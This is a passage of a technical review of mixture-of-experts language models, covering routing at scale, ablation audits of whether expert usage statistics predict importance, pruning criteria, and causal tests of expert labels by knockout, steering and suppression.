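An experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, a larger dense model, directly varied how much the model could adapt. With all attention layers frozen, random gates were 31.6 points worse than learned ones. Letting two of the 28 layers train reduced the gap to 12.9, and letting eight train reduced it to 6.9, almost entirely because the model with random gates improved. Attention gates choose which tokens to read, not which parameters to use, and in the 31-million-parameter model both gated versions remained far behind the dense model's 37.32. The results support the adaptation explanation by analogy, but they do not show how strong the effect is in mixture-of-experts layers.

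### Evidence from larger models

The mixture-of-experts models in the frozen-router experiments above have at most about 0.7 billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial models. Roller and colleagues' hash models reached 4.5 billion. Mohamud and colleagues tested their model without a router matrix at up to 2.01 billion parameters, where its loss was 2.785, compared with 2.782 for the learned router. This suggests that the matrix is unnecessary at that size, but the model still learns its routes, so the experiment does not test arbitrary routing.

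Researchers disagree about how the value of learned routing changes with scale. Aquino-Michaels cites Clark and colleagues' *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) as finding that better routing helps less as the experts gain capacity. Ternovtsii and Bilak warn that hashing hurts performance more as the number of experts grows, but in Roller and colleagues' experiments, having more experts favoured hashing.

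A recent model that uses hashing is DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, according to DeepSeek (2026). The developers replaced the dense feed-forward networks in the first few layers of the previous model with experts selected by a hash of the token, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The larger version does this in its first three layers, according to the technical notes in *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. The hash determines only which experts run, and a learned function still sets their gate weights, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*.

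Such a table suits the first layers. In gpt-oss-20b, Wang and colleagues compared the routes of "apple" in everyday text and in text about programming. The two sets of experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. A table loses little by ignoring the context where a learned router would depend mostly on the word. DeepSeek's choice shows that hashing is good enough for part of a very large model, but it is not a controlled comparison. The later layers of DeepSeek-V4, where context has more influence on the hidden state, still use learned routers.

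## Removing single experts to see whether usage statistics predict importance

Every expert in a mixture-of-experts model takes up memory, however rarely it runs, so engineers who compress a trained model often prune it by permanently deleting some experts. To choose which ones, they usually record statistics while the model processes sample text, then delete the experts that score lowest. Engmann and colleagues tested whether such statistics predict the effect of removing an expert from OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B or DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

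### The audit

Before removing anything, they computed four statistics for each expert over the whole test text:

- utilisation, the share of tokens for which the expert runs;
- activation norm, the size of the expert's output vectors;
- mean gate weight when active, the average of $g_i$ over the tokens for which the router selects the expert;
- activation spread, the standard deviation of the expert's outputs.

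They measured importance by zeroing one expert at one token in one layer and leaving the other experts as they were. If $L_t$ is the model's loss on the word after position $t$, and $L_t^{(-i)}$ is the same loss without expert $i$, the expert's importance at that position is

$$\Delta L_i^{(t)} = L_t^{(-i)} - L_t$$

A positive value means the model predicts the next word worse without the expert. An expert's importance can differ at every token, but its utilisation and activation norm are each a single number for the whole text.

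The audit has 60 cells, each combining one statistic with one layer of one model. There are four statistics, and each of the three models has five tested layers, spread over its depth. Engmann and colleagues followed the same steps in every cell:

1. Sample 200 positions from the test set of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.
2. At each position, rank the experts that the router selected by the statistic. Shared experts stay untouched.
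3. Zero the highest-ranked expert and record the change in loss.
4. Put it back, zero the lowest-ranked expert and record the change again.
5. Subtract the second change from the first.

If the statistic predicts importance, the difference should be positive on average. Comparing two experts at the same position also prevents differences in word difficulty from distorting the result.

A cell counted as significant only if both a paired t-test and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test found it significant. The t-test checks whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size instead of using their exact values, so a few extreme positions can't determine the result. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about one cell in 20 would look significant by chance, so Engmann and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons by dividing the threshold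 by the 20 cells in each model, which gives 0.0025.

As a control, they repeated the procedure with the token's own gate weight, which the router computes afresh for every token. If the control had also given no significant result, the procedure might have been too insensitive. With five cells per model, the corrected significance threshold was 0.01.

### Sixty null results and one signal

None of the 60 cells met the criterion, and all effect sizes were below 0.23 on a scale called Cohen's d. For paired data, this is the average difference $\bar{D}$ divided by the standard deviation $s_D$ of the differences:

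$$d = \frac{\bar{D}}{s_D}$$

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small. Because d depends on how much the differences vary, it can be small even when the effect is large at a few positions. Suppose that removing the higher-ranked expert raises the loss by an extra 0.5 nats at 5 percent of positions and makes no difference at the rest. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural; a rise of 0.5 nats lowers the probability of the correct word by 39 percent.) The average difference is then 0.025, the standard deviation is 0.109, and d is 0.23.

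The control's only significant result was at the last layer of OLMoE, where the expert with the highest gate weight for the token tended to matter more than the one with the lowest (d = 0.231, p = 0.0013). This is little help for pruning, because the model has to process the token up to that layer before the weight is known.

Engmann and colleagues base their argument on the contrast between this signal and the 60 null results, but one of those 60 results is almost identical to the signal.

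| Ranking | d | 95% interval | t-test p | Wilcoxon p | Corrected threshold | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation spread, last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.222 | 0.08 to 0.36 | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.0025 | Noise |
| Token's own gate weight, last layer of OLMoE | 0.231 | 0.09 to 0.37 | 0.0013 | 0.019 | 0.01 | Signal |

They reject the Qwen result because the Wilcoxon test does not confirm it. But the OLMoE result also misses its corrected threshold on that test, and both results pass at the ordinary threshold of 0.05, so a consistent rule would accept both or reject both. Engmann and colleagues report in a conference abstract that all 60 effects are below 0.17, but the Qwen effect is an exception.

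The control also doesn't rule out small effects. With 200 positions, a measured d has to reach about 0.22 to pass the corrected t-test. About four experiments in ten would pass if the true value were 0.2, and about one in twenty if it were 0.1. Engmann and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals are wide, about 0.14 on either side. They claim only that no statistic has a reliably positive effect, not that the effects are zero.

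They also argue that the signs of the effects vary from layer to layer, as random noise would. The signs do vary for utilisation and mean gate weight, but activation norm has a positive effect in 14 of its 15 cells, with an average d of 0.065. Noise alone would rarely produce so many positive effects if the cells were independent, although they may not be if they share positions. An effect this small is of little use for choosing between two experts at a given token, but the pattern looks more like a weak relationship than none.

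### Removing several experts at once

In a second experiment, Engmann and colleagues removed increasing numbers of OLMoE's eight active experts in one layer at a time, starting with the expert with the highest gate weight. They tested six layers at 500 positions each. The table shows the average rise in loss, in nats, for four of these layers. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Experts removed | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 (last) |
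|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

Removing seven of the eight experts worsened predictions by at most 0.083 nats on average at the tested layers from 0 to 9, while removing just two at the last layer worsened them by nearly twice that.

This explains how pruning can work even if the statistics it relies on are poor predictors of importance. If removing any one expert in a layer raises the loss by between 0 and 0.02 nats, the best criterion can beat the worst by at most 0.02 nats, so both look successful. Engmann and colleagues conclude that pruning methods succeed in such models because most choices of which expert to remove are harmless, rather than because the methods find the dispensable ones.

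Most of the experts in a layer are dispensable for most tokens, but removing them causes large losses on a few, which the averages don't show. With seven experts removed, the median rise in loss was below 0.02 nats at every tested layer, including the last. But at the worst 5 percent of positions, removing experts from the last layer raised the loss by at least 2.6 nats, which divides the probability of the correct word by about 14. In the earlier layers, the corresponding figure was as high as 0.71 nats, which halves that probability.

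It is also unclear whether the experts in a layer duplicate one another. The remaining expert might compute much the same thing as the other seven, or the layer might contribute little to predicting that particular word. The second explanation seems more likely, because the remaining expert has the smallest gate weight of the eight and OLMoE does not renormalise the weights. Most of the layer's output is probably gone, and the model relies on the other layers to predict the word. Removing the eighth expert as well would have tested this.

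Editing one layer causes small losses, but running fewer experts in every layer can cause large ones. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts*, ran fewer experts for every token in every layer, always keeping those with the highest gate weights. Across nine models, keeping about two thirds of the usual number preserved 98.8 percent of the original performance on average. But when Qwen3-30B-A3B ran only two experts instead of eight, it kept 13.5 percent of its score in mathematics and coding and 60.4 percent on multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. A long derivation needs many correct steps in a row, so small errors have more chances to do damage.

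### Masking the top-ranked experts

*DeepSeekMoE*, a 2024 paper from DeepSeek, had already tested for redundancy by masking experts instead of zeroing them. For each token, the researchers blocked a share of the experts that the router ranked highest and let it choose the usual number from the rest. Their own model had one shared expert and 63 small routed experts, seven of which ran for each token. They compared it with a model that used GShard, an older design, and had 16 larger experts, two of which ran for each token. They made the GShard experts 1.5 times the standard size so that both models had the same loss before masking, 1.808, on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text.

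As the team masked more experts, the loss rose faster in the DeepSeekMoE model than in the comparison model. They concluded that DeepSeekMoE's experts are less redundant, since its lower-ranked experts were worse substitutes for the top-ranked ones. Falke and colleagues describe this experiment as an early attempt to measure specialisation, and note that no measure is widely accepted yet.

DeepSeek-V2-Lite has the same kind of design, with small routed experts and shared ones, yet Engmann and colleagues class it as highly redundant. This is compatible with the 2024 experiment, which showed only that one design is less redundant than another. That experiment also replaced the preferred experts for every token, a far larger change than zeroing one expert at one position. Part of the rise in loss may come from replacement experts that were rarely trained on such tokens, a possibility with any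 swap in a trained model.

The masking experiment compares whole models, so it can't show whether heavily used experts matter more than rarely used ones. Another test in the same paper addresses this more directly by removing the shared expert, which has the highest possible usage because it runs for every token. When the team disabled it and ran one more routed expert in its place, the loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414. Usage and importance go together in this extreme case, although the rest of the model had trained with the shared expert always present.

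### Pruning criteria

The choice of pruning criterion matters in Mixtral-8x7B, which has only eight experts per layer and runs two of them for each token. Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 criteria on this model in *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs*. When they removed one expert at a time, a few removals raised perplexity sharply and others barely changed it. They then pruned one expert from every layer per round, retraining briefly between rounds. With half of the experts gone, the perplexity of the instruction-tuned version had risen from 7.82 to 9.99 when they always removed the expert with the smallest activation norm, and to 13.71 when they chose at random. Activation norm, one of the four statistics in the audit, was the best criterion overall and beat usage frequency.

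Random removal also gave inconsistent results in Mixtral. Removing a random eighth of the base model's experts gave a perplexity of 11.25 in one experiment and 7.94 in another. The first experiment removed experts in one step and the second in rounds, but one round removes an eighth, so the two procedures were the same at that point. The difference probably depends on which experts were drawn. Engmann and colleagues reply that Mixtral is much less redundant than the models they audited, and that the statistics may be valid there.

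Mild pruning gave the expected result in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one of the audited models. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) pruned a quarter of the model's experts using different combinations of three router statistics. The average score on general tasks was 51.0 with none of the statistics, 51.2 with frequency alone and 53.4 with all three. The other combinations scored between 50.8 and 52.5.

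The choice of pruning criterion matters more when more experts are removed. According to *SHAPE* (2026), pruning by frequency or gate weight works better than pruning at random, but it noticeably reduces performance even at moderate levels, and the advantage of a better criterion is clearest when 40 percent of the experts are removed. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, likewise found the largest differences at 50 percent. Using their own criterion, they removed half of the experts from two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, and lost no more than 2 percent in coding accuracy. Redundancy can therefore make criteria look interchangeable, but only while enough good experts remain no matter which ones are removed.

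### Importance at a token and importance overall

Utilisation can be a good pruning criterion even if it says nothing about importance at individual tokens. Ignoring replacements and effects on later tokens, the average cost of deleting expert $i$ is roughly

$$u_i \times \overline{\Delta L}_i$$

where $u_i$ is its utilisation and $\overline{\Delta L}_i$ its average importance when it runs. Suppose that two experts each add 0.01 nats to the loss when zeroed, but one runs for 20 percent of tokens and the other for 2 percent. Deleting the first costs ten times as much overall. Engmann and colleagues would find no difference between them, because they compare only experts that run at the same token. Their design measures the second factor and leaves out the first.

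They concede that their result does not directly refute pruning in practice, where engineers delete experts everywhere and then retrain. They argue that it rules out the token-level mechanism they say pruning relies on, but pruning by usage does not need that mechanism. *FN-Prune* (2026) still describes selection frequency as a good enough predictor of the damage from moderate pruning.

Lasby and colleagues' criterion multiplies two of the other quantities, the gate weight and the size of the expert's output, and averages the product, $g_i \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$, over the tokens for which the expert runs. The product equals the distance that zeroing the expert moves the residual stream, which Engmann and colleagues also measured. In Qwen1.5-MoE, from layer 6 onwards, experts whose removal moved the stream further also tended to affect the output scores more, with rank correlations between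 0.28 and 0.39. In OLMoE, this relationship became strong only at the last layer. Researchers can therefore predict part of an expert's average effect without removing it, at least in some layers.

### Effects that the audit could miss

The audit measures the loss only on the word right after the edited token, but some experts mainly affect later text. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found a handful of experts that produce enormous outputs, mostly for the first token of a text. The residual stream carries these values through the later layers, where they make the first token an "attention sink", a token that receives attention by default. Deleting these experts makes the sinks disappear.

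Deleting three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B raised perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86, while deleting three random experts from the same layers changed nothing. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, deleting two experts cut accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 37.8 to 9.8 percent. Those two are in layers 3 and 4, which the audit did not cover (it covered layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26). Su and colleagues identified these experts by the largest output each one produced, which is also a purely observational statistic, but the audit did not include it.

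How often these experts run is a poor guide to their importance. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen3-30B-A3B to classify comments by training extra vectors, which the model received either at the input or in every attention layer. They then masked the half of the experts in each layer that ran least often. In two of the adapted versions, this removed all three of Su and colleagues' experts, and every answer became unreadable. In a matched control that masked equally many experts but spared those three, the answers were readable again and the classification scores recovered to 0.803 and 0.768, compared with 0.816 and 0.805 before masking.

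An average over Wikipedia text can also hide effects on particular kinds of content. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) added noise to the subject's name in factual prompts, which weakened the model's preference for the right answer. They then restored parts of the original computation at the last token. In the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring a single expert in layer 44 recovered about half as much as restoring the whole layer, and more than restoring other active experts with similar gate weights. They tested this on 128 facts that were not used to choose the expert. In Mixtral, no single expert stood out this way, and only the pair of experts that ran together recovered more than comparable pairs.

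The effect of blocking heavily used experts also depends on the kind of fact. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) blocked the ten most-used experts in OLMoE and scored how highly the model ranked the right answer, with 1 meaning always first. The score fell from 0.96 to 0.68 for a country's language and from 0.80 to 0.66 for an object's category. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the score for an object's category fell only from 0.83 to 0.79.

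### The parallel with attention weights and saliency maps

Engmann and colleagues compare their result with two earlier ones. In *Attention is not explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that the attention a model places on an input word does not predict what happens when the word changes. In *Sanity checks for saliency maps*, Adebayo and colleagues found that maps highlighting the parts of an input that seem to matter most to the output could persist even after the researchers randomised the weights of the model being explained. In each case, people had treated something they observed in a model as a guide to what an intervention would do.

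The attention study is the closer parallel because it also compares an observed quantity with the effect of a targeted change. But an attention weight is specific to one input, while the four routing statistics are averages over a whole text. They could fail to predict an expert's importance at a single token because observed quantities are a poor guide to the effects of interventions, or because averaging hides differences between tokens. The token's own gate weight is also observational, yet it produced the audit's only accepted signal, which suggests that averaging is at least part of the problem.

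## Checking expert labels by knockout, suppression and rewriting

A usage statistic ranks experts by how much they might matter, while a label is a more specific claim about what an expert does. If an expert is correctly labeled a "time expert", removing it should make words such as "before" and "after" less likely, and running it where it would not normally run should make them more likely. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) tested both predictions in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*. They used the small models from their companion paper, where they found that different learned routers reach similar perplexity.

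### Labels read from output vectors

These models have eight layers of 1,024 experts, and each expert has a single hidden neuron. The expert consists of an input vector $a_i$ and an output vector $b_i$, and it adds

$$g_i\,\mathrm{SiLU}(a_i \cdot x)\,b_i$$

to the residual stream. SiLU is the function $z/(1+e^{-z})$, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and never falls below about −0.28. The token therefore affects how much the expert adds, but apart from small negative values the output always points in the direction of $b_i$.

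Ternovtsii and Bilak labelled each expert by multiplying its output vector by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into word scores, then taking the ten highest-scoring words. For expert 733 in layer 5 these include "London", "Paris", "Berlin" and "Rome", and for expert 760 in layer 7 they include "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier". Such a label describes what the expert promotes if it runs. The "family expert" of OLMoE-1B-7B was instead named after the tokens that the router sends to it.

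Most experts did not get a clear label. In a manual inspection of all 8,192 lists, about 15 percent of the experts had ten words from one category. Another 65 percent mixed several meanings, 12 percent promoted very common tokens or fragments left by splitting text into tokens, and 8 percent took in one kind of word and promoted another, such as suffixes after verb stems. Ternovtsii and Bilak call the experts "monosemantic by construction", which means that each has a single meaning. The construction guarantees only that each expert has a single direction, and one direction can raise the scores of unrelated words. The experts in the tests below had words that fitted a category, so the results apply at most to the clearly labelled minority.

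### Knockout

For each prompt, Ternovtsii and Bilak found the expert with the highest gate weight in each layer, set its two vectors to zero, and compared the next-word predictions before and after. They measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D = \sum_w p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the two sets of word probabilities. It is 0 when the predictions are identical. The largest value for a single expert was 0.468, for expert 420 in layer 6 on a medical prompt. After "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing this expert cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6 to 3.9 percent.

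The expert clearly matters for this prompt, but the result is weak evidence for any label. Ternovtsii and Bilak chose the expert by its gate weight and don't list the words it promotes. Their published example of a medical expert in layer 6 is a different expert, number 224, whose words include "pain", "disease" and "surgery". Also, "heart" or "lung" could have become more likely when "brain" became less likely, so medical words as a group might not have become less likely.

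Knockouts did the most damage in layer 0, where the average divergence was 0.232, compared with 0.162 in layer 6. But early layers mostly handle grammar, and the most specific labels are in the last two layers, so the size of the effect doesn't follow the clarity of the labels. Gate weights may partly explain the greater damage in layer 0. The router gives its first choice an average probability of 0.29 there and only 0.09 in the last layer, so removing the first choice takes away a larger share of layer 0's output.

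### Steering towards an expert

Knockout removes an expert from prompts that already use it. Steering makes the model use an expert more. The router in these models compares the token's position $p$ with those of the experts. To steer towards expert $t$, whose position is $c_t$, Ternovtsii and Bilak replaced $p$ with

$$p' = \frac{p + \lambda c_t}{\lVert p + \lambda c_t \rVert}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and all positions of length 1, the new position lies halfway between the token and the target expert, which is a large change. Suppose the token has a cosine similarity of 0 with the target and 0.8 with its original top-ranked expert, and the two experts are at right angles to each other. Steering raises the target's similarity to 0.71 and lowers the other expert's to 0.57. Because the router multiplies similarities by 30 before the softmax, the target now gets about 70 times the other expert's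 weight.

Steering towards a time expert in layer 4 raised the total probability of time words by a median of 321 percent over 44 prompts, some of which had nothing to do with time, such as "The recipe calls for". The probability rose on all but one prompt. Steering towards a place-name expert had a median effect of 56 percent over 39 prompts. Ternovtsii and Bilak also found experts for other categories by searching the output vectors or clustering their words. The effects for these categories ranged from 84 percent for small whole numbers to 3 percent for social words, with 71 percent for emotional words and 18 percent for scientific words.

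Relative increases like these depend heavily on the starting probability. A rise of 321 percent multiplies a probability by 4.2, which is possible only if it starts below 24 percent. On prompts that already favoured time words, the probability of those words rose from 17 to 49 percent, a smaller relative increase but still a gain of 32 percentage points. In tests with other prompts, steering towards time words had effects of 107 and 567 percent.

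The direction of the effect is also largely predictable from the weights. If an expert's output vector raises the scores of "before" and "after", running that expert at a high weight will raise them unless later layers cancel the change. Steering shows that later layers mostly don't cancel it, and that the expert, together with the rest of the model, is sufficient to produce more time words. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on this expert for them. Ternovtsii and Bilak report no matched control that steers towards an unrelated expert. General disruption is unlikely to make time words four times as probable, but it could account for part of the smaller effects.

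Steering towards one expert can weaken the effect of steering towards another in the same layer. When Ternovtsii and Bilak combined time steering in layer 4 with number steering in layer 7, the time effect fell only from 567 to 513 percent. When they steered towards the time and place-name experts at once, both in layer 4, it fell from 567 to 41 percent. They attribute this drop to the method, because moving the token's position changes its similarity to every expert in the layer. Steering also worked without this geometry in a model with a standard linear router, where adding a bias to a place-name expert's logit raised place names by 293 percent.

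### Suppression and the random control

Suppression comes closest to testing whether a labelled expert is necessary. Ternovtsii and Bilak masked one labelled expert and measured the probability of words from its category on prompts where those words would be likely. They then repeated the test with a randomly chosen expert.

| Labelled expert | Change in its category's words | KL divergence | Change with a random expert | KL divergence with a random expert |
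|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (layer 4) | −33.7% | 0.139 | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Place names (layer 4) | −23.2% | 0.512 | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Numbers (layer 7) | 0.0% | 0.000 | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Connectives such as "moreover" (layer 7) | −0.4% | 0.000 | 0.0% | 0.000 |

The contrast between the labelled and random experts in the first two rows is less decisive than it looks, because a random expert would probably not have run anyway. At most 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer run in any one pass, so a random expert has about a 1 percent chance of running for a given token. Even over a ten-token prompt, its chance of running at least once is only about 11 percent if the tokens' routes are independent. Blocking an expert that the router would not have selected changes nothing, so it gives the same divergence of 0.000 as blocking no expert at all.

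Ternovtsii and Bilak explain the failed tests the same way, writing that the number and connective experts had no effect because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. That is reasonable, but it applies equally to the random experts. The control therefore establishes only that an expert that runs matters more than one that doesn't, which is true whatever the labels are.

A fairer control would block another expert that ran for the same prompt in the same layer with a similar gate weight. The prompts were chosen to make the category's words likely, so an intervention that does general damage and makes the model less certain would lower the probability of those words. If blocking the other expert also lowered the probability of time words by 30 percent, the result for the time expert would have little to do with time. If it lowered that probability by only 2 percent, the label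 would have good support.

It is hard to guess which of these would happen. Engmann and colleagues found that removing most of the active experts from one of OLMoE's early or middle layers barely changes the average loss, so a selected control expert might do almost nothing there. But the knockouts in Ternovtsii and Bilak's own models often changed the predictions noticeably.

Blocking more experts at random would also have made the control more informative. Blocking 100 random experts in a layer that runs 12 would block 1.2 of those 12 on average. Ternovtsii and Bilak did block groups of up to 100 neighbouring experts around the time expert, and time words fell by 33.4 percent, no more than when they blocked the time expert alone. They take this to mean that the time expert accounts for the whole effect. But they publish results for random blocking only for single experts, where the control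 is weakest.

The divergences also cast doubt on whether the effects are selective. If time words start at 17 percent, as on the prompts that favoured them in the steering test, reducing their probability by a third adds only about 0.014 to the divergence. The measured value is ten times as large, so most of the change would have to be elsewhere, either in how probability is divided among time words or in the probabilities of other words. The same is probably true of the place-name expert, which had a smaller effect on its category and a much larger divergence.

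### Rewriting the output vector

In the last intervention, Ternovtsii and Bilak replaced the place-name expert's output vector and left the router unchanged. The probability of place names fell by 45.8 percent on relevant prompts and did not change on control prompts.

Rewriting is in one way a cleaner test than suppression, because the same experts run in the edited layer with the same gate weights, and no other expert takes the edited one's place. Only what the expert adds to the stream changes, which is what the label describes. However, the new vector may promote other words, which could be why rewriting had about twice the effect of suppression. Rewriting another selected expert with the same new vector would separate the effect of removing the old content from the effect of adding the new. The unchanged control prompts don't provide this comparison, because the place-name expert may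 not have run on them.

Even an accurate reading of a component's output vector can be misleading about its role. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) labelled neurons and other output directions in dense models by the words they promote or suppress, picked out those with words for truth or falsity, and tested which ones helped four models judge statements as true or false. One or two neurons per model accounted for just over half of the effect. Of the 81 labelled directions that these neurons could influence, 52 opposed the verdict more strongly as the neurons' signal grew. A label based on output words does not show this. In the one-neuron experts, activations are almost never strongly negative, so a simple reversal of sign is unlikely, but an expert can still promote its words in contexts where they are wrong.

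### Direct logit attribution

Reading a label from one output vector is not possible in larger models. A single expert in OLMoE-1B-7B has 1,024 hidden neurons, as many as an entire layer of the small models, and the direction of its output changes from token to token. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, had a language model write the labels instead, and tested them in four steps:

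1. From 2 million tokens of text, collect passages in which the expert's weighted output, $g_i \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$, is largest.
2. Show 20 of them to Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with the words the expert promotes most at its peaks, and ask for a description of 3 to 12 words.
3. Have the same model write 20 new test cases from the description alone, each with a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which it should promote. Check them by hand.
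4. Run OLMoE on each text and rank all 64 experts in the layer by their contribution to the target word's score.

For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. The test covered ten randomly chosen experts in each of layers 4, 9 and 14, for a total of 600 cases.

Herbst and colleagues measured the contributions by direct logit attribution, which relies on the residual stream being a sum. Before the stream becomes word scores, the model divides it by a normalisation factor $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is kept at the value it had in that run, the score of a word $t$ splits into one term per component, and the term for expert $i$ is

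$$A_{i \to t} = \frac{g_i\,E_i(x) \cdot u_t}{\sigma}$$

where $u_t$ is the vector that the final linear map uses for word $t$. The terms add up to the word's actual score, apart from any constant.

This method divides up the result of a completed run. It does not show what the score would have been without the expert, because every other term keeps the value it had with the expert present. When an expert is actually removed, later layers receive a different stream and may respond differently. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compared direct contributions with the effects of removal for attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) in dense models. They give the example of a head that contributes 0.5 directly to a word's score, but whose removal lowers the score by only 0.2 because the rest of the model makes up the other 0.3.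 Part of this compensation comes from $\sigma$. Removing a component often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for 30 percent of the compensation.

Attribution can also understate importance. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), an earlier study of compensation, found that removing early layers had large total effects even though those layers contributed almost nothing directly to the output. They matter because later layers use their results. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that reading the outputs of early layers as words is unreliable, but a third of their test concerns layer 4 of 16.

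### Matched and control prompts

On matched prompts, the labelled expert was usually either the largest contributor to the target word or among the eight largest. The top-eight criterion is easy to meet because only eight of the 64 experts run for each token. The other 56 contribute exactly zero, so any expert that runs and raises the target word's score is in the top eight. Ranking first is much more informative, since an expert picked at random from the eight would do so one time in eight.

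The control prompts were written for other experts in the same layer. In 80 percent of these cases, the router did not select the expert under test, which is about what chance would give. If routing were perfectly even, each expert in OLMoE would be idle for 56 of every 64 tokens, or 87.5 percent of the time. Herbst and colleagues nevertheless present the result as a sharp contrast with the matched prompts. The control result also has the same weakness as the random suppression test, because an expert that doesn't run can't contribute.

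The matched prompts show that the labels predict something about new text. A description written from one set of passages has captured a real regularity if it leads to sentences on which the expert runs and promotes the expected word. The two halves of the test are not fully independent, because the labelling model had already seen which words the expert promotes. Herbst and colleagues conclude that their approach captures the "true causal mechanics" of the model, although they changed only the prompts and never the experts. They close by advising readers to treat labels as tentative and check them by ablation.

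In one of Herbst and colleagues' case studies, expert 59 in layer 14 promotes vocabulary from role-playing games, such as "raid" and "dungeon", but the tokens it receives are mostly ordinary words like "and", "of" and "into". Routing counts alone would probably not have revealed its speciality. The researchers scored how far an expert's mix of words differs from that of the whole layer, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. At the finest level of detail, this expert scored 0.10 for the words it receives and 0.42 for those it promotes.

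Expert 60 in layer 9 shows the opposite pattern, with 0.18 for input and 0.13 for output. Its label is "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", but Herbst and colleagues found that it responds to fragments of spelling common in such names, and it also ran on the "uru" in "GuruFocus.com". They tested the label with prompts about Tokyo or Dhaka, which can't distinguish the two descriptions.

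### Experts with many unrelated roles

*RouterInterp* suggests that short labels fail because an expert handles a collection of unrelated narrow topics. Under this "superposed specialisation" hypothesis, experts take on several topics because there are far more topics than experts, and topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. Load balancing may also contribute, since it forces the router to spread similar tokens over many experts.

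The evidence is that, as mentioned earlier, the 20 features that best predict an expert fall into about 11 of 50 clusters. A single topic would give one cluster and random assignment about 16.6, so experts are more coherent than chance but far from having one subject. The method assigns each feature to only one expert, which could make each expert's features look somewhat more varied than they are. Expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, a randomly chosen example, processes words for bruises and other injuries, punctuation in code and legal citations, the endings of brand names, and the words "diode" and "resistor".

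The same study tested labels written by Herbst and colleagues' method under stricter conditions. The usual measure, F1, combines the share of predicted cases that are right with the share of real cases that are found, and a perfect label scores 1. Herbst and colleagues had reported scores above 0.8 for most experts, using equal numbers of passages with and without the expert. A label that fitted every passage would score 0.67 on that test. It would score 0.26 on the stricter test, which used 15 positive and 85 negative passages per expert. Their method averaged 0.305 there on OLMoE, and the labels for 19 percent of the experts were so narrow that they scored zero. Descriptions that list several topics per expert averaged 0.602. The two studies also used different scoring rules, so 0.8 and 0.305 are not directly comparable.

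Superposed specialisation predicts that removing an expert should harm several unrelated kinds of text. Researchers who label expert 2 an "injury expert", remove it, and test only medical prompts might see injury words become less likely and consider the label confirmed. They would miss any damage to circuit diagrams and source code. If an expert's work were divided evenly among 11 topics, a test on one topic would cover about 9 percent of it. Such a test can support the claim that an expert contributes to a topic, but not that it specialises in that topic alone. Testing the stronger claim requires text outside the labelled topic on which the expert also runs. *RouterInterp* describes when experts run and includes no knockouts, so it does not test this prediction.

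Its examples also come from much larger experts than Ternovtsii and Bilak's. An expert with a thousand neurons has more room for separate roles than one with a single neuron, although even 65 percent of the single-neuron experts had mixed meanings.

### Controls that do run

Lu and colleagues ran a restoration test on factual prompts, without starting from a label. To restore an expert, they added back the difference between its output in the original run and its output in a run with a noisy subject name. They then measured how much the score of the true answer recovered relative to that of a false one. They compared their candidate, expert 69 in layer 44 of the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with other experts that the router had selected for the same prompt, a kind of control that the suppression experiment lacked.

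On the 116 test facts for which the candidate expert ran, restoring its output recovered 0.513 points on average, while restoring the selected expert with the closest gate weight recovered 0.054. Gate weight therefore doesn't explain the difference, but the candidate might recover more because its output changes more. To control for this, Lu and colleagues shrank the larger of the two changes to the length of the smaller, and the candidate still recovered more (0.239 points versus 0.051). Over all 128 test facts, restoring the candidate's output from the matching fact recovered 0.463 points, while using its output from a different fact gave −0.032, so the content of the output matters as well as its presence.

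The candidate was the best of the active experts in 53 of the 115 cases where they could be ranked, and the restoration never made the true answer the model's first choice. In Mixtral, the same procedure picked an expert that did 0.175 points worse than its active control. That expert's average recovery of 0.099 would have looked like a success if the control had been a random expert that never ran, because such an expert would have recovered exactly zero.

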